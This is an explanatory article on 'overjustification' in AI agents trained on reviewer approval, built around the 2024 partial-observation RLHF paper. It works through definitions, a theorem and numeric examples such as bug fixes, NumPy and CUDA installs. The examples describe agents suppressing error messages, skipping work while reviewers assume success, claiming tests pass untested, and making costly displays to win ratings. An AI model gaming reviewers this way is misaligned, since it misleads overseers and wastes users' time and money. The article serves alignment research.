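# Overjustification in AI agents: costly displays of effort to reviewers who see only part of the work

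## What does it mean for an AI agent to overjustify its work?

In AI research, overjustification is a failure that can arise when developers train a system on people's approval. The system gives up some performance to make its good work easier to see, because the people who rate it can reward only what they see. The idea dates from 2024 and belongs to the study of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. A related and better-known failure is deception, in which the work looks better than it is, but an agent can overjustify its work without deceiving anyone.

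Suppose a developer asks a coding agent (a program that uses a language model to read files, edit them and run commands) to fix a bug. The agent finds the faulty line within two minutes, corrects it, and confirms the fix by running the tests once. It then runs the same tests four more times, adds a dozen tests for cases the developer never mentioned, and writes a two-page account of everything it considered. The account is accurate, but the developer has to pay for the extra computing, wait for it, read the two pages and maintain a dozen more tests. If this extra work finds no problems and its main effect is a better rating than the fix alone would have earned, the agent has overjustified its work.

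Parts of this pattern are easy to find in real logs. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,200 runs of coding agents on a standard set of bug-fixing tasks. In one run, Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, fixed a bug in the web framework Django. It ran the same test eight times without changing its fix between runs, kept getting the same error, and wrote four nearly identical test scripts. Repeated tests of this kind appeared in 50% to 83% of tasks, depending on the agent and the model behind it.

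Hu and colleagues trace the repeats mainly to agents not knowing how a particular project runs its tests, trying to recover a test's result, or stalling, so the repeats shouldn't be read as showing off. Their study measures the resources the repeats use, but not whether they improved anyone's opinion of the work, which waste must do to count as overjustification.

The evidence on extra tests is equally ambiguous. According to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), coding agents add or change test files in 23% of their commits (saved batches of changes), compared with 13% of other commits. This may mean that the software is better tested. But Wang, Yang and colleagues point out in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) that when an agent writes both the code and its tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence. The user then has to judge both the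 code and whether the tests capture the request.

### How approval turns into training

Ratings can push an agent to overjustify its work because they train it on a reviewer's opinion of that work, which may not match its quality. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In its simple form, the agent attempts a task twice and a reviewer, typically a person but sometimes another model, picks the better attempt. Developers collect many such comparisons and train a second model, the reward model, to predict the picks, so that it can score new attempts. They then adjust the agent, by trial and error over many attempts, until its work scores higher. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the agent directly on the comparisons.

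In theory this can work very well. The standard theory assumes that a reviewer's choice is close to a coin toss when two attempts are nearly equal, and that the reviewer nearly always picks the better one when the gap is large. How often reviewers prefer one attempt therefore shows how strongly they prefer it. If they choose attempt A over attempt B 80% of the time, we can calculate the gap in value between the two. With unlimited comparisons, we can recover the value of every attempt, up to a constant that doesn't affect which is best. Real people's errors are less regular than this, but the assumption is generous to the method, so any problem that arises even under it deserves attention.

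The theory also assumes that reviewers see the agent's whole trajectory, the full sequence of states it passes through on a task, including each file it opened, each command it ran and each error it met. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and studies partial observation. Most reviewers see only a log, or just the final report, the message in which the agent tells the user what it did and how it went. The paper gives the example of ChatGPT, which can read web pages that its user never sees. The user still clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, and OpenAI's privacy policy allows the company to train on those clicks.

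Since then, agents have come to do much more of their work out of sight. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) describes about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each user instruction set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. The agent also wrote about 2,400 words per turn, all of which a reader would have to read after every instruction to follow the work in full.

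People often let agents work without checking each step. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 within a few months. New users let the agent run without approving individual steps in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still paying attention even though they had stopped checking each step. These users were customers at work. Raters hired by a developer for training may have more time and better tools, but the trajectories they review are just as long.

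The account that reaches a reviewer can also overstate or understate what the agent did. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compares agents' final messages with their command logs. It counts, among other things, runs in which the agent claims that tests pass without having run any, and runs in which it edits files and then writes almost nothing about them. A reviewer who sees only the message would probably overrate the first kind of run and could easily underrate the second, which might contain excellent work.

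More cameras and longer logs would not fully close the gap. Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, said in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, an episode of Daniel Filan's podcast, that he and his co-authors also had in mind limits on how well people can reason about what they see. Someone playing chess against a machine sees the same board, but if the machine works through ten times as many lines of play, it has in effect seen facts about the position that the person has not. The paper's mathematics covers only missing observations, so the extension to limited understanding is a motivation for the work rather than one of its results.

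### The couch and the broom

Lang and colleagues identify two ways training can go wrong when the reviewer sees only part of the agent's work. In deceptive inflation, the reviewer overestimates the work more than they would overestimate the best possible agent's, so it looks better than the best agent's work. In overjustification, the reviewer underestimates the work less than they would underestimate the best agent's, but the work is actually worse.

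Emmons explained the two ideas to Filan with a story about being told to clean the house as a child and wanting to go out and play instead. One strategy, deceptive inflation, is to sweep the dirt under the couch so that the parents see a clean floor and think the house is cleaner than it is.

In the other strategy, the child does clean, but detours through the living room with a broom on every trip between rooms so that the parents, who are watching television, will see it. The parents now correctly believe that the child is cleaning, but the child keeps walking in front of the television, and the cleaning takes longer. Emmons explained that "justification" means correcting a reviewer's too-low opinion, and "over" means that the correction takes away from the task.

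A variant in the same conversation more closely resembles an agent working in the background. A robot washes the dishes in a room with no camera, then comes out holding a clean porcelain plate. The plate is good evidence of what happened in the room, but it is now in the wrong place, and the robot could have dropped it while carrying it out.

In all these stories the household bears the burden, while the agent's training score only goes up. This differs from what economists call costly signalling, in which the sender bears it.

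Lang and colleagues give an example in which overjustification is not a nuisance but still causes a loss. A doctoral student meets an advisor for one hour a week. The student could cover last week's work in 15 minutes and leave 45 for deciding what to do next, but instead spends the full hour on last week's work, in far more detail. The advisor ends up better informed about that work, but the two have not planned the coming week.

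(Correction: the stray words "I find..." at the end of the paragraph above should be deleted.)

In another example from the same paper, an agent installs software and a reviewer reads the log. By default, a successful installation leaves no message. A suspicious reviewer may conclude that the agent skipped the step, so training can favour an agent that turns on verbose logging, even though the reviewer would rather not read the pages of output.

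The child in Emmons's story wants credit, but an agent can overjustify its work without wanting anything or having any picture of what its reviewer believes. If attempts that display effort happen to earn better ratings, training makes them more common. Emmons told Filan that the authors deliberately left the agent's inner processes out of their definition of deception, and their definition of overjustification leaves them out too.

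### A word from psychology

Psychologists had used the word for decades before this with a different meaning. In their overjustification effect, people who are rewarded for an activity they already enjoy lose inner motivation and enjoy it less afterwards.

The classic experiment is Edward Deci's from 1971, described in *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019). Deci had 24 participants solve spatial puzzles over three sessions. In the second session, one group earned a dollar for each puzzle it solved, while the other group was never told about money. During an eight-minute break in the first and third sessions, the experimenter left the room and secretly recorded how long participants kept working on the puzzles when they were free to read a magazine instead. The paid group spent much less break time on the puzzles in the third session than in the first, a larger drop than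 the unpaid group's.

The difference was only marginally significant with so few participants. Better support came in 1973, when Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett promised some schoolchildren a "good player award" for drawing. Days later, those children chose to draw significantly less than children who had received no award. A 1996 article called the effect a myth, but a 1999 analysis of more than a hundred experiments found it again, chiefly for tangible rewards that people expect. Richard Ryan co-wrote both that analysis and the 2019 account, and he developed the underlying theory with Deci, so this history comes from one side of the dispute.

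Lang and colleagues call their use of the word "a nod" to the overjustification effect in psychology, but that effect is a poor guide to what AI agents will do. The paper's definition of overjustification compares how good the work is with how good the reviewer thinks it is, and does not involve motivation. Deci accepted that payment gets people to work while it lasts, and found the harm after it stopped. An AI agent overjustifies because rewards shaped its behaviour, and the harm occurs while the rewards continue. Praise, the human reward most like a thumbs up, did not reduce interest in Deci's experiments.

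An AI agent can overjustify its work without saying anything false. Filan suggested to Emmons that someone worried about what an AI is doing might be glad of an agent that takes pains to keep people informed. Emmons largely agreed, and described overjustification less as a new danger than as a trade-off between doing good work and letting people know about it. But the loss is real, and it is hard for a reviewer to spot because it consists of work the agent could have done instead. The advisor could check the student's hour-long account of last week, find every detail correct, and still not notice until the hour is over that there is no plan for next week.

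## Why does training on approval lead to overjustification or inflated results?

Training on approval selects agents by how good their work looks. A worse agent can therefore beat the best one, but only if the reviewer overrates it more, or underrates it less, than they do the best one. Lang and colleagues proved this for a mathematical model of training, and how far it applies to real agents depends on the model's assumptions.

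### The model

A task moves through a finite set of states. A state is everything about the world at one moment that bears on the task, such as the files on a disk, the installed programs and the text on a screen. The agent's policy assigns a probability to each available action in each state. The action the agent takes then changes the state, sometimes partly by chance. The task ends after a fixed number of steps.

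The model represents the reviewer's values as a reward for each state. A trajectory's return, G, is the sum of its rewards, though later ones may count for less. Because of chance, one policy can produce many trajectories, so a policy's true return, J, is the average of G over them. The best policy is the one with the highest J. The rewards cover everything the reviewer cares about, including the reviewer's own time, so a finished task with ten pages of log to read can be worth less than the same task without the log.

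The reviewer sees observations, such as lines in a log, rather than the states that produce them, and several states can produce the same observation. The reviewer forms a belief that assigns a probability to each trajectory that could have produced the observed sequence. The value the reviewer gives the attempt, G_obs, is the average return of those trajectories, weighted by their probabilities. The policy's apparent return, J_obs, is the average of G_obs over the trajectories the policy produces.

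Suppose a working bug fix is worth 10 to a developer and no fix is worth 0. An agent can fix the bug and report it in one line, or write the same line without fixing anything. The developer sees only the line and thinks there is a 70% chance that the bug is gone, so either attempt appears to be worth 7. The agent could also fix the bug and demonstrate the fix so thoroughly that nobody could doubt it, but this takes extra time that the developer values at 2. That attempt is worth 8 and also appears to be worth 8.

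### What training learns from the choices

The developer now compares two attempts and picks one. In the model, the probability of picking attempt A over attempt B is

σ(β × (G_obs(A) − G_obs(B))), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

This reviewer is the standard theory's noisy reviewer, which researchers call Boltzmann-rational, except that it compares apparent values instead of true ones. β measures how reliably the reviewer picks the attempt that seems better. With β = 1, the developer picks the demonstrated fix over the quiet one 73% of the time, because the demonstrated fix seems better by 1. A developer who could see both trajectories in full would pick it only 12% of the time, because it is actually worse by 2.

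Standard training assumes the reviewer saw everything, so when it reverses σ, it treats the 73% as evidence that the demonstrated fix is actually better by 1. Across all attempts, it recovers G_obs, up to a constant, instead of G. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy with the highest average value, which is the one with the highest J_obs. This is Lang and colleagues' Proposition 4.1, which assumes unlimited comparisons and training that finds the actual maximum.

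Emmons told Filan that when nothing happens by chance, training in effect ranks all trajectories by the reviewer's estimate and picks the top one. If the reviewer can't see what makes a trajectory excellent, training will instead pick one whose merits are visible.

Lang and colleagues argue that the same problem arises in methods that skip the reward model, such as direct preference optimisation, because it originates in the reviewer's choices. They rely on a 2023 result by Hejna and Sadigh about a more general method, which produces a policy that maximises the implicit reward that best matches those choices. If the choices are based on partial observations, this implicit reward again amounts to G_obs.

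### Two errors and two failures

For a single trajectory, the overestimation error is G_obs − G if the reviewer overrates the trajectory, and zero otherwise. The underestimation error is G − G_obs if the reviewer underrates it, and zero otherwise. A policy's errors are the averages of these over its trajectories. Both averages can be above zero for the same policy, since a reviewer may overrate some trajectories and underrate others.

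Compared with a reference policy, an agent can raise or lower the reviewer's overestimation error or underestimation error, which gives four kinds of behaviour. Raising either error misleads the reviewer, while lowering it informs them. At a given level of true quality, an agent gains approval by raising overestimation or lowering underestimation. It loses approval by revealing hidden failures or leaving good work unseen.

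Lang and colleagues define their two failures by adding a second condition to each of the behaviours that gain approval. Deceptive inflation means a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent return than the best policy. Overjustification means a lower average underestimation error and a lower true return than the best policy. The condition on apparent return comes from a philosophical account of deception by Park and colleagues, in which a deceiver causes false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, in this case approval. Because of the condition on true return, an agent that corrects a reviewer's low opinion without lowering the true return does not count as overjustifying.

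The three ways of handling the bug come out like this:

| What the agent does | True return | Apparent return | Overestimation error | Underestimation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the bug, reports in one line | 10 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Fixes the bug, demonstrates it at length | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixes nothing, reports in one line | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The quiet fix is the best policy, with a true return of 10, but reviewers underestimate it by 3, so its apparent return is 7. The demonstration has a true return of 8, and reviewers don't underestimate it, so its apparent return is also 8. Training selects the demonstration because it has the highest apparent return. The resulting agent overjustifies its work, since it eliminates the underestimation error but lowers the true return from 10 to 8.

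Oddly, the agent that fixes nothing also meets the definition of overjustification, because the developer doesn't underestimate it at all and its true return is lower than the best policy's. An agent can avoid being underrated by displaying its good work, but also by doing no good work. In one of Lang and colleagues' software experiments, an agent that skips an installation likewise counts as both overjustifying and deceptively inflating.

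An agent can also overjustify by choosing work that nobody could mistake for something terrible, as in another of their examples. With illustrative numbers, the best option is worth 10 but looks exactly like a disaster worth −20, while the next best is worth 8 and looks exactly like an option worth 6. If the reviewer thinks the two options in each look-alike pair are equally likely, the best option appears to be worth −5 and the next best 7. Training therefore favors the next best option, even though the agent never puts on a display. The formal definition of overjustification thus covers more than agents showing off their effort.

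### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 4.5 compares the trained policy, which has the highest apparent return, with the best policy, which has the highest true return. If neither policy has the highest return on both measures, and a given state always produces the same observation, then the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the best policy.

The proof needs only arithmetic. For any trajectory, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals G_obs − G, because one of the two errors is always zero and the other is the size of the gap. Averaging over a policy's trajectories gives

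J_obs − J = average overestimation − average underestimation.

For the quiet fix, this is 7 − 10 = 0 − 3. Writing the equation once for the trained policy and once for the best policy, and subtracting, gives

true return lost + apparent return gained = overestimation added + underestimation removed.

For the demonstrated fix, this is 2 + 1 = 0 + 3. By assumption, the trained policy has a lower true return and a higher apparent return than the best policy, so both terms on the left are positive, and at least one term on the right must be too. If the trained policy added overestimation, it meets both conditions for deceptive inflation, since its apparent return is also higher. If it removed underestimation, it meets both conditions for overjustification, since its true return is also lower.

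The theorem fails without the requirement that the best policy doesn't already have the highest apparent return. Suppose a developer believes every one-line report. The quiet fix and the missing fix then both appear to be worth 10, so training doesn't favor either and may produce the agent that does nothing. The developer overrates that agent by 10, but neither definition applies, because the agent looks no better than the best policy and the developer wasn't underrating the best policy. Most people would still say that the agent deceived the developer. The paper's appendix restates the theorem without this requirement, so that version is not quite correct.

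The appendix also contains a more general result that is easier to use. It applies to any two policies, optimal or not, when one looks better to reviewers but is worse. A developer could therefore compare an agent before and after a round of training. If approval rose while true quality fell, the newer agent must show at least one of the two failures relative to the older one. If approval and true quality both rose, the result does not show whether either failure occurred.

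### How much an agent can spend on display

The equation also limits how much true return an agent can lose through overjustification. This limit follows from the definitions but isn't one of the paper's theorems. If the trained policy adds no overestimation, the true return it loses plus the apparent return it gains can't exceed the underestimation it removes. It can't remove more underestimation than the best policy had, so the true return lost is at most the best policy's underestimation error.

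In the bug example, the developer underrates the quiet fix by 3, so it appears to be worth 7 instead of 10. A demonstration that reduced the work's value by 3.5 would leave it worth 6.5. A developer who doesn't overrate the demonstrated work would prefer the quiet fix, so training would never select the demonstration. If a reviewer underrates quiet good work only slightly, overjustification can cause only a small loss.

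The limit applies to agents that look at least as good as the best policy, as agents do after successful training. An agent halfway through training could look worse than the best policy and also have a lower true return, so it could waste any amount. The limit also fails once overestimation rises, because an agent that the reviewer overrates by 100 can lose up to 100 more in true return and still be rated higher.

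*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a related inequality, under which a worse policy can win on ratings only if the reviewer's error shifts in its favour by at least as much as the true return it loses. The paper doesn't separate overestimation from underestimation, and it treats the whole shift as an advantage from deception. But the developer's error about the demonstrated fix moves from −3 to 0. This shift of 3 exceeds the loss of 2, and the developer ends up with the right opinion. Unless the two kinds of error are separated, an agent that gives up too much true return to correct a reviewer can't be told apart from one that fools the reviewer.

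### How much depends on the assumptions

The model's reviewer chooses in an unusually orderly way, but choosing differently would not always avoid the problem. Lang and colleagues give a small example in which no way of choosing leads training to select the best action. The agent has three actions, A, B and C. C is the best, and its result usually looks the same as B's, but it occasionally ends with the result of A. If the reviewer prefers the look that B and C share, training selects B, which produces that look every time. If the reviewer prefers A, training selects A. Whether a training system could recover the true return by taking the reviewer's limited view into account depends on the task.

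The theorem also requires deterministic observations, meaning that a given state always looks the same to the reviewer, although different states may look alike. Randomness would break the step in which training infers values from the reviewer's choices. Suppose the reviewer sees a random part of the log, so that attempt A looks better than attempt B by 4 half the time and equally good the other half. The reviewer picks A 98% of the time when it looks better and 50% of the time when it looks equal, or 74% overall. Inverting σ at 74% gives a gap of about 1, although the average gap is 2. So when reviewers make random spot checks, training may not optimize exactly J_obs. The arithmetic of the proof still holds, and any agent with a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy still shows one of the two failures.

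The agent in the model sees the full state, while real agents often don't know whether their own work succeeded. Filan suggested that the result would probably extend to an agent that sees more than the reviewer but not everything, and Emmons said he had been thinking about such cases for later work. The proof compares only the returns and errors of two policies, so it still holds if "the best policy" means the best one available to an agent with the same limited view.

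A less obvious assumption is that training scores whole trajectories. Emmons told Filan that a system could also work out a separate value for each state. It might then learn that the reviewer liked the result but disliked the display, and get the result without it.

Using the best policy as the reference needs some defence, because nobody can observe that policy on a real task. Emmons explained the choice to Filan with the example of a phone book. An agent that stands still leaves you ignorant of the name on page 79, and another agent could have read you that page, but it would be strange to call the first agent deceptive. Comparing agents with one that does the task as well as possible avoids this problem, because that agent wouldn't read out the phone book either when nobody wanted it to. Emmons and his coauthors considered letting researchers choose any reference, but decided that this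 gave too much freedom to get the comparison wrong.

Filan pointed out a drawback of using the best policy as the reference. If that policy happens to keep people very well informed, an ordinary agent that informs them less can count as deceptive by comparison. Emmons agreed that a more modest reference could be sensible, but doubted that the theorem would still hold with one. The general result in the appendix shows that the conclusion holds for any reference that is actually better than the agent but looks worse.

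Because the definitions ignore intent, an innocent act can count as a failure if the reviewer reasons poorly about it. Emmons and Filan discussed a robot that opens a refrigerator door in front of someone who concludes that it has cleaned the whole house. Emmons said the definition makes most sense for trained agents. Opening a door once means little, but if opening doors reliably earns a thumbs up, training will produce a robot that opens doors.

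The agent doesn't have to deserve credit for what it displays. In an abstract example from Lang and colleagues, recast here with rooms, chance puts an agent in a good room or a bad room, and the reviewer can't tell the two apart. An agent in the bad room has to go straight to the lobby. An agent in the good room can go straight there or stop in the bad room on the way. Stopping lowers the true reward, but it takes extra time, and only an agent that started in the good room can take that long. Training can therefore favour the stop, although the reviewer learns from it only that the agent was lucky in where it started.

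### Where written reports fit

Lang and colleagues' model assumes that observations depend on the state of the world and not directly on the agent's actions. They say this leaves out an AI system that manages your savings and falsely assures you that they are growing. The assumption seems to rule out the most common case, since an agent's final report is the same kind of message.

The model can include reports if we treat their text as part of the state. Writing a report is then an action that changes the state, and the reviewer observes the part of the state that contains the text. The time it takes to read the report lowers the reward. An agent may word its report differently each time without breaking the assumption of deterministic observations, because the randomness is in what the agent writes, not in what the reviewer sees after it is written. Li and colleagues achieve the same result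 more directly, with a version of the model in which the observation can depend on the whole trajectory, including actions.

This makes reports fit the mathematics, but much more then depends on the reviewer's belief. In the paper's software examples, the reviewer considers only trajectories that could have produced the log, and there are never more than two. An agent can write "all tests pass" after almost any trajectory, so the sentence rules out very little. Its effect depends on how far the reviewer trusts such sentences, which is an input to the model. Lang and colleagues also concede that in complex settings people don't hold beliefs about entire trajectories, only about a few features that matter to them.

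### A reviewer who knows the agent

The problem disappears if the reviewer knows exactly which policy produced the work, knows how the environment behaves, and reasons perfectly. Lang and colleagues prove that apparent return then equals true return. The reviewer doesn't need to see any of the work, because someone who knows the policy and the environment can calculate how well the policy does on average. If a developer knows that an agent fixes 70% of bugs, they value the work behind a one-line report at 7, which is its true average value. The developer overrates each failure by 7 and underrates each success by 3, but these errors cancel out on average.

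The developer's 70% may be accurate for the agents they have worked with, but if they apply it to every one-line report, an agent that always fixes the bug gets the same credit for that report as one that never does. The reviewer in the proof revises the figure for each policy, which no real reviewer could do while training keeps changing the agent.

Filan noted that the reviewer's belief also affects which agent training produces. If the reviewer thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent is deceptive, training produces an agent that overjustifies its work, whereas if the reviewer puts the chance at 1%, it produces one that deceives, so the belief turns out to be wrong in both cases. An accurate belief would have to lie somewhere in between, where training produces an agent that matches it. Emmons said that he and his co-authors had thought about this, but their paper takes the reviewer's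 belief as fixed and analyzes only the agent that training then produces.

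## When does showing the work earn more than doing it quietly?

An agent benefits from showing its work when the reviewer would judge it poorly enough for working quietly. That threshold depends on the task, how much the agent loses by making the display, and its other options. Lang and colleagues calculate the threshold exactly for two small examples in which an agent installs software and a reviewer reads the log. In one example the display is a longer log, and in the other it is an action the agent should never have taken.

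### A success that leaves no trace

In the first example, the agent installs the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Installing Python always succeeds and leaves a message in the log. Installing NumPy may fail, which produces an error message. If it succeeds, no message appears unless the agent turns on verbose logging, which the reviewer dislikes.

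Suppose Python is worth 1 to the reviewer. (The exact figure doesn't matter, because every option below includes it.) A working NumPy adds 5, a failed attempt subtracts 1, and a verbose log subtracts r from a success. Suppose also that NumPy installs correctly half the time and that r is 1.

An agent that installs NumPy quietly gets 6 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so its true return averages 3. Verbose logging reduces the value of a success to 5 and the average true return to 2.5. An agent that stops after installing Python gets 1.

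The reviewer recognises a failure or a verbose success immediately, but a log that shows Python and then nothing is ambiguous. The agent may have installed NumPy quietly, which is worth 6, or skipped it, which is worth 1. The reviewer's trust, t, is the probability they assign to the quiet installation. The silent log then appears to be worth 1 + 5t, which is 1.5 for a reviewer with a trust of 0.1 and 5.5 for one with a trust of 0.9.

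| After installing Python, the agent | True return | Apparent return at trust 0.1 | Apparent return at trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs NumPy quietly | 3 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Installs NumPy with verbose logging | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Skips NumPy | 1 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

At a trust of 0.1, half of the quiet agent's runs end in a visible failure, and the reviewer rates the other half at only 1.5, even though they are perfect. The reviewer rates verbose logging much higher, so training selects it. This lowers the agent's true return by 0.5 but removes an underestimation error of 2.25.

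If verbose logs annoyed the reviewer more, training would still favor them until r reached 3. At that point they would reduce what the agent achieves by 1.5, half of the quiet agent's total. Above 3, skipping NumPy looks better than installing it verbosely, so the agent stops installing it.

The same comparison gives the level of trust at which training changes its choice. Verbose logging appears to be worth 2.5 whatever the reviewer's trust, while skipping appears to be worth 1 + 5t. The two are equal at t = 0.3. Below this, training produces an agent that displays its work, and above it, an agent that skips the work and lets the reviewer assume the best. For any chance of success p and any penalty r, provided that the quiet installation is the best policy, the threshold is

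t = (p(6 − r) − 1) / 5.

With r = 1, this equals p − 0.2. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time will therefore use verbose logging for any reviewer whose trust is below 0.7, while one that succeeds 30% of the time will do so only if trust is below 0.1. The reliable agent uses it for more trusting reviewers because it has more successes to show, even though it has less need to prove itself. An unreliable agent risks a visible failure each time it tries.

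Training does not lead to quiet installation, the best policy, at any level of reviewer trust. A quiet installation that succeeds gets the same rating as skipping, because the logs are identical, and one that fails gets a lower rating. Skipping therefore gets a higher average rating as long as the installation can fail. Even a reviewer with almost complete trust, who correctly rates the quiet agent at about 3, would rate the agent that skips at almost 6.

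### A failure in the open

In the second example, the agent installs the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on the card. This time, a successful installation always appears in the log, but the agent can suppress error messages. If the log shows only the driver installation, the agent either stopped there or tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error.

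The drivers are worth 1 and a working CUDA adds 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts a further r, again 1. An attempt is worth making only if it succeeds more than a third of the time. Suppose it succeeds a tenth of the time. The best policy is then to stop after the drivers, for a true return of 1. An attempt with ordinary logging has a true return of −2.5.

Suppose a reviewer sees a silent log and is 90% sure that it hides a failure. A hidden failure gives the user a total of −5, so the reviewer values the silent log at 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 1 = −4.4. An attempt that fails and reports its error is worth −4, so the reviewer prefers an error message to a silent log. The agent that correctly leaves CUDA alone therefore gets the lowest rating possible for a run in which the drivers work.

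Training therefore favors an agent that tries to install the software with ordinary logging, even though the installation will probably fail and trying loses 3.5 on average. The agent tries anyway because the attempt shows that it isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues call this "quintessential overjustification behavior". Each line in the log is an ordinary message about something the agent did, so a reviewer who looked only for excess words would miss the waste, which is in the action itself.

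The level of suspicion at which this begins has a simple meaning. It is the point at which silence looks as bad as an open failure. If s is the probability the reviewer gives to a hidden failure, silence appears to be worth 1 − s(5 + r), and this equals −4 when

s = 5 / (5 + r).

With r = 1, the reviewer has to be about 83% sure that silence hides a failure. If concealment were much more serious, with r = 45, being 10% sure would be enough.

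Below the threshold, training leads to an even worse policy, in which the agent attempts the installation and hides any error. If the attempt fails, the reviewer sees the same log as if the agent had stopped, and if it succeeds, the reviewer sees CUDA working. Compared with stopping, a hidden attempt can therefore raise the agent's rating but never lower it, whatever the reviewer believes.

The same reviewer, still with a suspicion of 0.9, gets perfect behaviour on an easier task. If CUDA installs correctly half the time, the best policy is to attempt the install with ordinary logging, which has a true return of 3.5, and training selects it. The agent types the same command in both cases, so a reader can't tell whether it is overjustifying without knowing how likely the command was to succeed, which the log doesn't show.

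### Proving innocence and good luck

A display can be worthwhile even if the reviewer isn't very suspicious, as long as what they fear is bad enough. The paper's appendix gives an abstract example, recast here with a database of private records. The agent can finish its job at once, enter the database first, or pass through a harmless place where the reviewer can see it. The reviewer can't tell an agent inside the database from one that has finished.

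Suppose each step after the job is done is worth 1 and entering the database carries a penalty of 20. Finishing at once leaves three such steps, worth 3. The visible detour uses one of them, leaving 2. A visit to the database also uses one, and the penalty brings the total to −18. If the reviewer sees nothing and assigns only a 10% probability to a visit, finishing at once appears to be worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 18 = 0.9. The detour appears to be worth 2, so training selects it. With these numbers, training selects the detour whenever the reviewer assigns a visit a probability above about 5%.

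The same logic applies to the earlier example of an agent that detours through a bad room to show that it started in a good one, except that the agent is demonstrating good luck rather than innocence. Suppose the good room is worth 10, the bad room −2 and the lobby 0, and ignore the example's discount on later rewards. If the agent goes straight from the good room to the lobby, and the reviewer thinks it equally likely to have come from either room, the reviewer estimates its return at 4 instead of 10. Stopping in the bad room on the way reduces the true return to 8 but raises the reviewer's estimate to 8.

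If the good room had been worth only 1, the agent would have gone straight to the lobby. The detour would still lose the agent 2, but it would reveal too little to make up for the loss. The agent therefore has more reason to make such a display when it has been very lucky than when it has been slightly lucky.

If the values are reversed, the agent hides its bad start instead. When it starts in a room worth −10 and could pass through one worth 2 on the way to the lobby, passing through is best. But if it goes straight to the lobby, the reviewer thinks it might have started in the better room and estimates the value at −4 instead of −10. Training therefore favors going straight to the lobby, even though the agent gives up the 2.

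In all these examples, the reviewer gives every quiet agent the same rating, based on the average quality of the work that could lie behind the silence. An agent whose work is better than that average gains by showing it if the higher rating outweighs the effort of the display, while an agent whose work is worse gains by staying quiet. The quiet NumPy installation is underrated because the work is excellent but the reviewer can't tell it apart from no work.

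### A test with a simulated reviewer

Lang and colleagues checked the two thresholds by simulating training, without human raters or language models. For each pair of possible trajectories, a program calculated the exact probability that the theoretical reviewer would prefer one to the other. The CUDA example has eight possible trajectories, and so 28 pairs.

The researchers then trained a reward model on these probabilities. The model was just a list of numbers, one for each state, which they adjusted 113,400 times to fit the reviewer's choices. They then computed the policy that earns the most reward under the learned numbers. They repeated this procedure for many combinations of the penalty r and the reviewer's trust or suspicion, keeping the chance of success fixed at one half.

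In the CUDA example, the trained agent switched from hiding errors to ordinary logging exactly where the formula predicted. In the NumPy example, the results matched the formula in all but four cases. In those four, the agent installed NumPy with verbose logging, though the formula predicted it would skip NumPy.

The paper doesn't explain the exceptions, but the form of the reward model may account for them. Leon Lang, the paper's first author, acknowledges in a blog post that a model which adds up scores for separate states may not be able to represent the reviewer's view of a whole trajectory. It can in the CUDA example, but in the NumPy example an installed Python seems to add 1 to a run that ends in a visible failure and 1 + 5t to a run that ends in silence, so no single score for Python fits both. A compromise between the two values makes skipping look worse than it does to the reviewer.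 This would push training towards verbose logging, as in all four exceptions.

Emmons expressed to Filan the hope that a system that learned a value for each state might get the result the reviewer likes without the display. The simulated reward model did value each state separately, but training still led to verbose logging when trust was low. In this example, "NumPy installed quietly" and "NumPy installed verbosely" are different states with separate scores, so praise for one doesn't raise the other's score. A reward model that recognised a working NumPy in both might do better, though it would also have to account for the reviewer's low rating of the quiet one.

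This is good evidence that the algebra describes what a standard learning procedure does with such a reviewer, but it can't show how much real people trust a silent log. The simulated reviewer also never tires or misreads a log, and it considers at most two explanations for what it sees, so real training will probably switch less sharply from one behaviour to another.

### An agent that displays nothing

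When trust is 0.9, training produces the agent that skips NumPy. The reviewer thinks this agent's work is worth 5.5 when it is worth 1, which is deceptive inflation. The paper's results table also marks the agent as overjustifying, even though the agent hasn't displayed anything. The appendix's discussion of this case mentions only the inflation.

The table applies the definition correctly. The quiet agent succeeds half the time, and the reviewer rates each success at 5.5 instead of 6, so its average underestimation error is 0.25. The agent that skips has no successes to underrate, so its error is zero. Its true return is also lower, at 1 compared with 3 for the quiet agent, so both conditions for overjustification hold.

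Underestimation also falls when an agent does less good work, as with the agent that fixes nothing in the bug example. The condition on true return should capture the return lost to the display, but an agent that is worse for any other reason also meets it. The definition doesn't require the loss to result from giving reviewers information.

A small feature of the best policy can also decide whether an agent is labeled as overjustifying. When the CUDA agent hides its errors on the easier task, at a suspicion of 0.5, the table lists only deceptive inflation. The best policy on that task leaves a message whether it succeeds or fails, so the reviewer never underrates it, and hiding errors has no underestimation to remove. Hiding a failure and skipping a task seem equally unlike showing off, but only skipping counts as overjustification here.

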